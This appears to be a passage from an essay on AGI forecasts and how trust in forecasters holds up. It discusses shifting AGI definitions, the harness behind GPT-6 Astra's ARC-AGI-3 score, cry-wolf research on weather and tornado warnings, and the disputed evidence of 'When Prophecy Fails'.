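| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel verifies it | Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to research methods (until 2030 at the latest) |
| April 2026 | None | Nothing, on Willison's reading |

The Information reported the 2023 terms, and summaries of its report differ. *OpenAI is turning its attention to ‘superintelligence’* (Wiggers, 2025) gives the profit figure as the whole definition, while The Decoder describes the figure as an addition to the charter's wording.

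Profit is a poor measure of intelligence, because a company could earn $100 billion from a popular product with narrow abilities. But the profit test did give Microsoft some protection. According to TechRadar, before October 2025 OpenAI alone could trigger the clause, and it stood to gain by doing so. A profit test is harder to meet just by announcing success, although people could still disagree about what counts as the "ability" to generate profits.

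The panel addressed the conflict of interest, but OpenAI (2025) announced the panel without publishing a definition for it to apply. Six months later, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the clause no longer has any effect. If he is right, OpenAI could now declare AGI without persuading a panel or changing what it owed Microsoft. There is no evidence that this prompted the declaration that followed in September.

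### Dropping the term, or declaring victory

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has moved away from the term "AGI". Fortune (2025) called this striking because OpenAI had raised billions of dollars on the promise of AGI. Altman later suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central. In a 2026 podcast interview quoted by Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", said it was "sort of" here, and said that OpenAI's staff talked more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence".

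There is a decent argument for dropping the term "AGI". Henry Papadatos of the French non-profit SaferAI says in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that the term made sense when AI systems could only play chess or Go, and means less now that they are quite general. Altman predicted AGI by 2030, according to TechSpot (2026), and that date has not passed, so he has no missed forecast to hide. But if the term is meaningless, nobody can ever score his prediction, and continuous progress has no point at which a forecast about it comes due. Anthropic's replacement term, "powerful AI", at least came with a demanding definition.

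Other executives have declared that AGI is here. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, did so twice in 2026. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reported the first claim in March. On 6 September Huang posted that "AGI has arrived", this time because of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The two claims are consistent only if he changed what he meant by AGI, and his September post didn't define the term.

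OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more careful at Astra's launch, saying he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but leaving users to decide whether the model qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most paid work, but the launch publicity relied heavily on a set of puzzle games.

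### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's third test, with a score of 99.9%. The test consists of unfamiliar games on coloured grids. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error.

The score rewards efficiency as well as success. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each completed level:

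score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 100%

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%.

The result also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. A harness controls how the model sees the grid, what tools it has and what it remembers. The benchmark doesn't fix these choices, as *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out, so a score means little unless one knows which harness produced it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two:

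| Harness | What Astra could carry from one move to the next | Best score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chose to keep | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Provider Adapter | Its private reasoning too, with summaries of long histories | 99.9% | $18,817 |

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, far above its best result on the Standard harness.

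OpenAI had objected to the official set-up on 29 July, five weeks before Astra's launch. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness threw away the private reasoning of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew long. When OpenAI turned on settings that it already used in its own products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

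This is a reasonable complaint, since a person playing a game doesn't forget her plan after each move. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, largely accepted it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports him saying that general settings available to every customer were fair, but a harness built for the benchmark was not. The earlier Decoder article shows why he makes this distinction. With a hand-made harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

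But OpenAI's launch table listed Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which was measured with the Standard harness. A footnote disclosed Astra's settings, but most readers would have taken the two figures as comparable. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admits that it had repeated the comparison and gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is still a very large improvement in two months.

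Sceptics can misuse the lower figure too. ARC Prize advertised the test with the line "Humans score 100%", but this is true only in the sense that people could solve every game. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra scored 62.7% on different games, so the comparison is rough, but its score does not prove that it is far below an ordinary person. The human baseline may also have become easier. In March The Decoder described the baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players, but ARC Prize's September article describes it as the median among players who completed the level.

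ARC Prize called Astra's results meaningful progress but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It explained that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. It says it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) doesn't include that warning, but Chollet gave a similar one in December 2024, when an OpenAI model did well on the first ARC test. He wrote that passing the test did not amount to AGI, and that AGI would be here only when people could no longer devise tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

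By that rule, making a harder test after each success isn't evasion. The foundation also previewed its third test before the second had been beaten. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) dates the preview to July 2025, and the winning competition entry on the second test that year scored only 24%. The weakness of Chollet's rule is that someone can always look for one more task. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if people couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He didn't say how long they could search, which makes it harder to hold him to this.

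In March 2026, the paper *ARC-AGI-3* called its benchmark the only one of its kind that AI had not saturated. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scoring 97% or more on it, without naming the harness used for each score.

### When sceptics raise the bar

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote in *Machines Who Think* (2004) that once a machine solves a problem, people stop treating the ability to solve it as evidence of intelligence. This is called the AI effect. Rodney Brooks, who now keeps the scorecard on driverless cars, complained in 2002 that people dismiss a system as "just computation" once they understand it.

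Chess is the standard example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue had won a game against Garry Kasparov, he said he had once thought that chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. This is a clear example of the AI effect, but Hofstadter was also admitting an error, because he gave up his earlier claim. He was also right about Deep Blue, since it could only play chess.

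Hofstadter conceded more in 2023, when he told an interviewer that recent language models had overturned some of his core beliefs. He said he had always thought machines rivalling human intelligence were too far away to worry about. He didn't offer a new reason to discount the models' abilities.

Some sceptics gave dates or waiting times that can be checked. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years or even longer before a computer beat people at Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, about eighty years earlier than Hut had suggested. The researchers in AI Impacts' surveys also underestimated progress on narrower tasks.

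The economist Bryan Caplan made a stricter commitment. After ChatGPT got a D on one of his midterm exams in January 2023, he bet that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams by early 2029. GPT-4 got an A within about three months. Some readers suspected that it had learned from the answers on his blog, so he tried it on a new exam, and it got another A. Caplan publicly admitted his surprise. He had tested whether the obvious excuse was true, which few of the experts Tetlock interviewed seem to have done.

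The Turing test is a harder case. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years, after five minutes of questioning, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person. That forecast lapsed in 2000. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges talked to a person and a machine at the same time, and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. Without those instructions the figure was 36%, which still meets Turing's standard. But judges also picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so the standard is lower than it sounds. Although machines have passed the test Turing described, a sceptic can fairly ask for a longer one with expert judges, as the rules of Kurzweil's bet require.

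Critics have also accused Marcus of changing his standard for AGI. When Huang announced AGI in September, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that Marcus helped to write a definition of AGI, then shifted the argument to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. If this is his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, Forrester is right that the requirements are difficult, since they include discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize. But Marcus and Brundage published them in December 2024, long before Astra, so Marcus didn't invent them to avoid conceding.

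### Telling a correction from an evasion

The best argument for changing a definition is that a system can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests and at checkers, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. His observation gave readers good reason to doubt that a computer able to beat the world chess champion, as Deep Blue did nine years later, could do much else.

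In a recent example, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, almost four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this with the model's results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, where it improved much less on its predecessor. It did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Training the model on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3 would explain this pattern, but the results don't prove that Anthropic did so.

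A change to a milestone's definition is more likely to be honest if someone pointed out the flaw in the old definition before the result, if the author also applies the new definition to old claims, and if the author's changes do not always favor the author.

| Change | Flaw named before the result? | New standard applied to old claims? | Who benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter: chess doesn't require thought | Not by him | Yes, he dropped his own | Mixed: he lost a prediction but kept his view of the mind |
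| ARC Prize: a perfect score isn't AGI | Yes | Yes, it treated the first test the same way | ARC Prize, which makes the next test |
| OpenAI: models should keep their reasoning | After Sol's low score, but before Astra's high one | Not in the launch table | OpenAI |
| Huang: AGI arrived in September | He named none | No, his March claim stands | Nvidia |

OpenAI's case shows why one question isn't enough. Its technical complaint was sound, but it was wrong in how it used the new setting afterwards. Answering the last question requires a record of several changes, because an honest correction can also benefit whoever makes it. ARC Prize does well on this question despite its interest in persuading people that new tests are needed. It admitted that it had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, and that Astra had used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

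As with driverless cars, the old forecast is still wrong even if changing the definition is justified. Someone who said in 2020 that no machine would pass a five-minute Turing test before 2040 should count that forecast as a miss and then explain why she now wants a harder test.

### Where written criteria fail

Metaculus's question on "weakly general" AI has written criteria. A single system must pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize's silver award, score 90% on a test of ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited practice. Because these criteria are written down, nobody can drop one unnoticed when a model they favour fails it.

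But the criteria have become harder to apply. The Loebner Prize contest has not taken place since 2019, so someone has to judge what an equivalent test would be. The system must also have been trained on fewer than ten SAT papers. That was a sensible guard against memorising when the question was written, but developers now train models on much of the web and rarely publish the full contents. A model could be excellent at mathematics and still fail to qualify, or nobody might be able to tell whether it qualifies. The milestone may therefore be delayed partly because nobody has run the tests.

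Loosening the rule would be unfair to people who forecast a late date because of it, but keeping it may leave the question open after most people have stopped caring about the answer. A better solution is for Metaculus to leave the old question unchanged and open a new one beside it, so that forecasters have to give a date for each.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids relying on tests that may become obsolete by asking whether most of its panellists will agree that AGI exists. Panellists can judge systems that nobody had imagined when the question was written. But if they raise their standards each time AI improves, the forecast is partly about their future opinions, and a forecaster who is right about the technology could still be judged wrong.

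## How audiences treat forecasters who were wrong

Even when written criteria settle whether a forecast failed, listeners decide for themselves whether to keep trusting the forecaster. Hardly anyone has studied this with AI forecasts. Most of the evidence comes from weather warnings, where people receive many forecasts from one source and soon learn which were wrong, and from experiments with fictional witnesses and advisers.

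### False alarms in the laboratory

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy falsely shouts "wolf" so often that nobody helps him when a wolf does come. Psychologists call this loss of trust the cry-wolf effect. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested it in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* with a game in which students decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. LeClerc (2014) gives the details in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*.

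Salting cost $1,000 in game money, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it was worth salting whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Over 60 nights, most of the students received a temperature forecast and advice from a computer program. The program recommended salting when the chance of freezing was above a threshold, which differed between groups. Lower thresholds produced more false alarms but missed fewer freezing nights. Some students also saw the probability of freezing. At the end of each game month, the students rated their trust from 1 to 6.

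| Program's threshold | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 of 18 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 of 18 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 of 18 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 of 18 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Trust generally rose as false alarms fell, though the researchers called the effect moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. For students who saw only advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, to the quality of their decisions or to how often they followed the advice. All four programs gave false alarms more than half the time, so the experiment can't show how people treat a forecaster who is usually right.

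Students also gave the worst program, the 40% one, fairly high ratings. It missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and anyone who always followed its advice would have finished with nothing. Always following the 20% program would have left them with $15,000, yet students trusted the 40% program at least as much. A public that judged forecasters this way would favour those who rarely warn of anything.

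People can also give up on good advice quickly. In an earlier version of the game, the program advised salting on 42 nights and was wrong on 25 of them, but its advice was reasonable given the costs. Students followed it for an average of three nights before abandoning it.

### Whether stating a probability helps

Students who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions, followed the advice more often, and trusted the forecasts more, with an average trust rating of 2.74 compared with 2.49 for those who didn't see it. At the 20% threshold, adding the probability improved decisions and compliance more than raising the threshold did, though the gain in trust there was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). One likely reason is that a student who was told the chance of freezing was 25% has less cause to feel misled when the roads stay clear.

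But a low probability can discourage people from acting. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, when the chance of freezing was just high enough to justify salting, about 17% to 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of disaster may therefore keep her listeners' trust and still fail to persuade them to prepare. In another game about costly precautions, the cry-wolf effect was stronger for flat recommendations to act because they implied false certainty. Forecasts that combined a probability with a recommendation had most of the advantages of both.

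### Tornado warnings

About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared deaths and injuries across areas with different false-alarm rates, using records from 1986 onward. They estimated that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people where the rate was one standard deviation higher. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons therefore saw merit in reducing false alarms, even though forecasters who warn less readily miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover.

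Deaths are a more serious measure than trust ratings in a game, but they don't show what the victims thought of the warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, used four surveys of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states and found no such effect. A county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people took shelter. Residents' estimates of that rate were unrelated to the true figure, and people generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Oddly, those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves. These findings rely on survey answers, which may differ from what people do in a storm.

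These results may conflict less than they seem to. Residents can't react to a false-alarm rate they don't know, but they can react to false alarms that disrupted their own lives. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation, where an evacuation alarm kept going off by mistake. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

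LeClerc also reviews more encouraging field studies, which found that most people who evacuated unnecessarily before a hurricane would do so again, and that people tolerated false alarms better when they could see what had caused them. That gives forecasters a practical reason to explain openly why a predicted date was wrong.

AI forecasts differ from these warnings in ways that should mostly weaken the effect. A student in the salting game could see 38 false alarms in one session, while someone who follows AI news may wait years for one prominent date to pass, and the next date often comes from a different forecaster. Most readers lose nothing when a date for AGI passes, whereas the students paid for salt and the residents of Carnation left their homes. A government that has passed laws or spent money because of a forecast is closer to the position of those students and residents.

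### Confident and wrong

People usually find confident speakers more credible, until they see those speakers make a mistake. Tenney and colleagues (2007) showed participants testimony from witnesses who were sure or unsure of a detail that proved to be wrong. Roughly in line with Bayes' rule, the mistake damaged the credibility of the sure witnesses more, and the unsure ones could end up looking more credible.

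Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found the same penalty for advisers, but only when listeners learned how accurate the advisers had been. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers were more persuasive whether or not they were right. People were also less interested in paying to see the records of more confident advisers.

Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found that people disliked advisers who said they were "not sure" but didn't mind advisers who gave probabilities or ranges. A forecaster who confidently gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 may therefore lose little influence by not claiming certainty.

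Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) found that inaccurate weather forecasts reduced trust even after the forecasts had improved. In a study by Kadous and colleagues (2009), investors thought accurate financial analysts were more competent and trustworthy, and were more willing to buy their next reports. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) suggests that blaming a computer model for an error may not protect a forecaster's reputation. In that experiment, a technician's failure lowered people's opinion of the technician on all eight measures. When the technician had used AI, the failure had no significant effect on trust in the AI. However, the researchers didn't test whether the two effects differed, and the experiment involved repair work rather than forecasting.

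*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that experts necessarily lack a track record of predicting AGI itself. Listeners can check a forecaster's shorter-term predictions instead, but few are likely to make the effort.

Audiences also don't hear a representative sample of experts. *Expert Political Judgment* found that the experts journalists consulted most were more overconfident and less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. Journalists want a clear and confident story, which hedgehogs, Tetlock's term for experts who rely on one big idea, are better at supplying. Suppose 30 of 100 experts are hedgehogs, and television producers invite each of them four times as often as anyone else. Hedgehogs will then make about 63% of the appearances. If producers don't check past forecasts, hedgehogs will keep this advantage even after the dates they predicted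 turn out to be wrong.

People with money at stake don't reliably punish forecasters for missing dates either. Investors kept backing companies that had missed their dates for driverless cars, and a shareholders' lawsuit over Musk's predictions failed. The British research council seems to have doubted AI even before Lighthill reported the field's disappointments.

### Warnings that prevent the event

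A warning can fail to come true because people acted on it. In the 1990s, programmers feared that computers that stored years as two digits would break down in 2000. Governments and companies spent billions on repairs, little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. Critics of the spending say that countries that spent far less also had little trouble, though some may have benefited from repairs that software makers had already made elsewhere.

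When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, how much a listener should doubt the warning depends on whether people took precautions. Suppose she is 50% sure that a danger is real, and a real danger would cause a disaster 60% of the time if nobody acted. By Bayes' rule, if nobody acts and nothing happens, her belief should fall to 29%. If precautions cut the 60% to 6% and nothing happens, it should fall only to 48%, so she should hardly blame the person who warned her. But this excuse requires evidence that the precautions worked, because otherwise anyone whose predicted disaster never happened could claim credit for preventing it.

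If governments regulate AI carefully and no catastrophe follows, a forecaster's warning may have helped prevent it. That could excuse a failed prediction of catastrophe, but not a missed date for AGI, unless the regulations slowed its development. A forecaster who predicts both should keep the two predictions separate.

People considering a warning expect listeners to judge them by the outcome. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, ran ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, people imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus, and were less willing to warn the public under their own names (4.56 on a seven-point scale) than anonymously (5.25). In another, 500 AI researchers worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe AI risk than for warning of a likely but smaller one. They had some reason to worry, because even judges and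 lawyers thought a warning less justified when the danger didn't materialise. People who had said the danger was unlikely received less blame and more trust.

Others worry that warnings are too easy to give. A discussion of *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* uses the example of a shepherd for whom a wolf would be 100 times as bad as giving a warning. For his neighbours, a wolf would be only ten times as bad as answering one. It therefore makes sense for him to warn them when the chance of a wolf is above 1%, but for them to come only when it is above 10%. If he keeps warning at 5%, nineteen out of twenty alarms will be false, and the neighbours will sensibly stop coming even though he has been honest. They will then ignore him on the day he is sure. He could avoid this by telling them the probability each time. The essay itself, on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, recommends scoring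 the records of people and movements that give warnings, since most warnings of unlikely events should turn out to be false alarms.

### Trust in AI forecasts

No survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much the public or policymakers trust AI forecasters after a missed or revised date. Polls have covered attitudes to AI itself. YouGov (2026) found in February 2026 that 58% of Americans trusted AI little or not at all, but someone can distrust a chatbot and still believe a forecast about it. Marcus described a White House adviser as angry over *AI 2027*'s revised dates, but that is only one person's reaction.

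In the most relevant experiment, researchers told some of 2,440 American adults that AI would cause large job losses, giving the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060. Reading any of the forecasts made people more worried about losing jobs to technology, but the earlier dates generally didn't worry them more than the later ones, and none of the forecasts changed which policies they supported. If this holds more widely, naming an early year draws little extra public attention to a forecast. Forecasters may also suffer little when that year passes, because people who took no notice of the date are unlikely to remember it. Policymakers and journalists probably pay closer attention to the dates.

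Some people who take AI risk seriously fear that short timelines will make the public trust them less. In 2023, one of them imagined the public in 2028 finding the 2023 warnings of extinction silly. If dangerous AI were still ten or twenty years away, support for precautions might collapse just as the danger grew. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus warns that nobody may listen when true AGI arrives. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, has said that people are already discounting the predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world".

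Defenders reply that very few people predicted a catastrophe by a date that has passed. In 2023 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton expected AI smarter than humans in 5 to 20 years, which could be as late as 2043. Asking for a law against a risk is also different from predicting a disaster if the law doesn't pass. One defender asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, and nobody produced one that met the defender's standard. But fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the defender's followers were mostly sympathetic. The defence is weaker for predicted dates for AGI, since several of those have passed.

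If AI keeps doing impressive things, people may remember a 2023 warning about AI's dangers as early instead of foolish. But if AI is useful and seems harmless, they could just as easily conclude that the worriers were wrong. A long wait doesn't always destroy trust. Campaigners have warned about nuclear war since the 1960s without losing their audience, though few of them named a year.

A loss of trust in forecasts may also do less political damage than either side assumes. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that people supported six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The consultancy's messages had failed to make a plausible case for that worry. Campaigners could therefore argue for such policies without naming a year for AGI.

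Forecasters who sincerely expect AGI soon can't avoid the risk by naming a later date. If they say 2040 to protect their reputations and AGI arrives in 2029, they will have misled their audience about the years when a warning could have done the most good. They can instead publish the probability they give to each period and say beforehand what they will conclude if the early years pass without AGI. The weather experiments suggest this would protect some of their credibility. It would also make their warnings less dramatic, and some campaigners doubt that hedged language can get politicians to act quickly.

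## Research on failed prophecies and how far it applies

The best-known study of what believers do when a predicted date passes is about a flying-saucer group near Chicago. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that aliens would rescue her followers the day before. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. They described what happened in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956).

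Neither the aliens nor the flood came. Early on the 21st Martin received a new message that God had spared the world because her group had spread so much light. The book reports that the members, who had been turning reporters away, now contacted the press themselves. Festinger and his colleagues concluded that the failure had made the members more eager to win converts. They attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they hold conflicting beliefs or act against a belief. A member who had given up a great deal for the prophecy couldn't easily abandon it, but she also couldn't deny that the day had passed. Persuading others would make her feel surer that she had been right.

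The book did not expect this of every disappointed believer. It set five conditions:

- She holds the belief with deep conviction, and it affects how she acts.
- She has done something for it that is hard to undo.
- The belief is specific enough for events to refute it.
- Those events happen, and she recognises them.
- She has the support of other believers.

People who are convinced of a belief and have made sacrifices for it struggle to give it up, even when a clear refutation makes it hard to keep believing. According to the theory, whether they keep their faith therefore depends on having other believers around them. Someone who faces the failure alone will probably lose her faith, but a group can stay together and look for recruits.

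### The case against the book

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) uses recently unsealed research notes from Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan to argue that every major claim in *When Prophecy Fails* is false.

The book's argument depends on the group having recruited little before the date and a great deal after it. Kelly found a lot of recruiting before it. Martin's messages from April 1954 told her to gather friends and spread the news. Her most important followers, the physician Charles Laughead and his wife Lillian, sent copies of her messages to flying-saucer clubs. According to the book, nobody published the announcement that Charles Laughead sent to more than fifty editors and publishers, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken himself wrote in his notes that newspaper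 publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

The researchers also seem to have judged similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots. On 18 December, after the aliens had failed to appear at an earlier predicted time, she spent an hour and a half explaining it to an Air Force sergeant. The researchers described the salesman's visit as part of a quiet period and the sergeant's as an example of energetic recruiting.

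The members' new interest in reporters has a simpler explanation. Before the 21st they were busy preparing to leave the planet, and the newspapers were mocking them. Afterwards they had time to talk and a reason to give their own version of events. An observer who visited on Christmas Day found the group welcoming but saw no "recruitment process as such".

The group dispersed within weeks, and in 1955 Martin told a magazine editor that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". She later taught other followers under the name Sister Thedra. Kelly searched the twenty-four volumes of her teachings that those followers compiled and found that none of them defends or even describes the flood prophecy. The Laugheads also stopped promoting the prophecy, though they kept writing about aliens and Kelly found no record that they formally recanted.

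The researchers also interfered far more than they admitted. The group took Riecken for a spiritual authority, and Martin called him "Brother Henry". When the aliens failed to arrive, Riecken mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead followed him out, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead answered with a speech that people still quote as evidence of dissonance: "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and began to write the message that explained why there had been no flood. Another observer invented a dream about being rescued from a flood and pretended to channel messages from aliens.

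This interference ruins the study as evidence of what a group does when left alone. But it doesn't support the book's theory, because the researchers mostly encouraged belief and the group still collapsed.

Kelly goes further and claims that the researchers knew their main claims were false. His evidence for this is mixed. The notes show that they knew of recruiting that they left out of the book. A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger described a group of 25 to 30 people who "believed completely", whereas the book had counted only eight heavily committed people among the 33 who attended meetings in Michigan. But Riecken took Laughead's speech as confirmation of the theory, which suggests that he sincerely believed it. The researchers may have misled their readers unintentionally, by noticing every sign that supported their theory and overlooking the rest.

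### What counts as giving up a belief

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of beliefs about UFOs, told The Debrief (*Alarm Bells Went Off*) that Kelly's focus on recruiting was "a bit narrow". He thought Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. He accepted that the original study had ethical problems, but didn't think they damaged the idea of cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly believes.

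Kelly anticipates the point about UFOs. *When Prophecy Fails* also discussed the Millerites, American Christians who expected Christ to return in 1844, and it didn't suggest that they should have given up Christianity when he failed to appear. By the same standard, Martin could give up the flood prediction and still believe in aliens. This seems right as a reading of the book, but it means Kelly has shown only that belief in one specific prediction ended, while the broader outlook that produced it survived for decades.

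Whether Martin recanted is also debatable. She told the editor that she had never really expected a spaceship, although on the night itself she had repeatedly sent her followers outside to meet one. Charles Laughead suggested that "it was our spirits that were lifted". The Debrief calls this more nuanced than a simple admission of error, and it looks more like redefinition. Within two years, though, Martin had plainly given up on dating a cataclysm, telling a newspaper that nobody could know the hour.

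The same question about which belief is at stake applies to AI forecasters, since someone who predicted AGI by 2025 can give up the date and still be sure that AGI is coming.

### Other groups that missed a date

Later researchers looked for the same effect in other religious groups. Their results are easier to follow if one considers separately whether people kept the belief, whether they recruited more, and whether the group survived.

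| Group | Belief afterwards | Recruiting | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin's group, 1954 | Lasted some days; disputed after that | Disputed | Dispersed within weeks |
| Church of the True Word, studied by Hardyck and Braden (1962) | Largely kept | Did not increase | Survived "quite well" |
| A Baha'i sect, from 1980 | Kept by leaders, lost by followers | Membership fell | Survived "with difficulties" |
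| Jehovah's Witnesses, several dates | Kept by the organisation, which set new dates | Fell | Survived |
| Universal Link, 1967 | Reinterpreted | No noticeable increase | Survived "for a time" |

The quoted judgments about whether each group survived come from a table by Dawson (1999), a sociologist of religion. The book's most famous claim, that groups recruit more after a prophecy fails, has very little support, because no group outside the original study clearly did so.

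Belief and survival varied more, and Kelly's summary of one study is too brief. He writes that Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden looked for enduring conviction and recruiting in a Pentecostal group, "but it did not" produce them. Hardyck and Braden reported that the members came out of their fallout shelters with their faith largely intact but did not try to convert anyone. Their study failed to replicate the recruiting, but it supports the claim that belief can survive. Dawson's verdict of "quite well" fits their account better than Kelly's summary does.

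Kelly's other summaries cover recruiting and morale and are easier to reconcile with Dawson's table. Joseph Zygmunt (1970) found that Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after failed predictions, and Richard Singelenberg (1989) found the same among Dutch Witnesses, who had expected the end in 1975. The organisation still exists, so a movement can survive the damage a failed date does to its recruiting.

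The Baha'i sect is the best case for studying repeated failed predictions. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, by Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, describes how its members entered fallout shelters on 29 April 1980 to wait for a nuclear war that they expected to kill a third of humanity within the first hour. This was the first of many predictions that failed up to 1995. Kelly reports that an earlier study by Balch and two colleagues found that the 1980 failure reduced the group's size, conviction and enthusiasm. According to the abstract of the later study, the leaders kept their faith in the failed prophecies over the whole period, but the followers did not.

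Leaders have more to lose than followers by conceding that a prophecy failed, and they are the ones reporters interview. Followers who lose faith usually say nothing in public and stop turning up, so spokespeople can give a misleading impression of their community. A study of AI forecasters that relied on prominent people's statements would likewise miss readers who had quietly stopped believing them.

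### Whether groups usually survive

Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, makes the strongest argument that failed dates rarely destroy a religious group. He thinks outsiders overrate the prediction's importance because it is the only part of the religion that interests them. Members also have a system of belief, rituals and friends, and a missed date leaves most of this in place. He even writes that within religious groups "prophecy seldom fails", because members nearly always find a way to see it as fulfilled.

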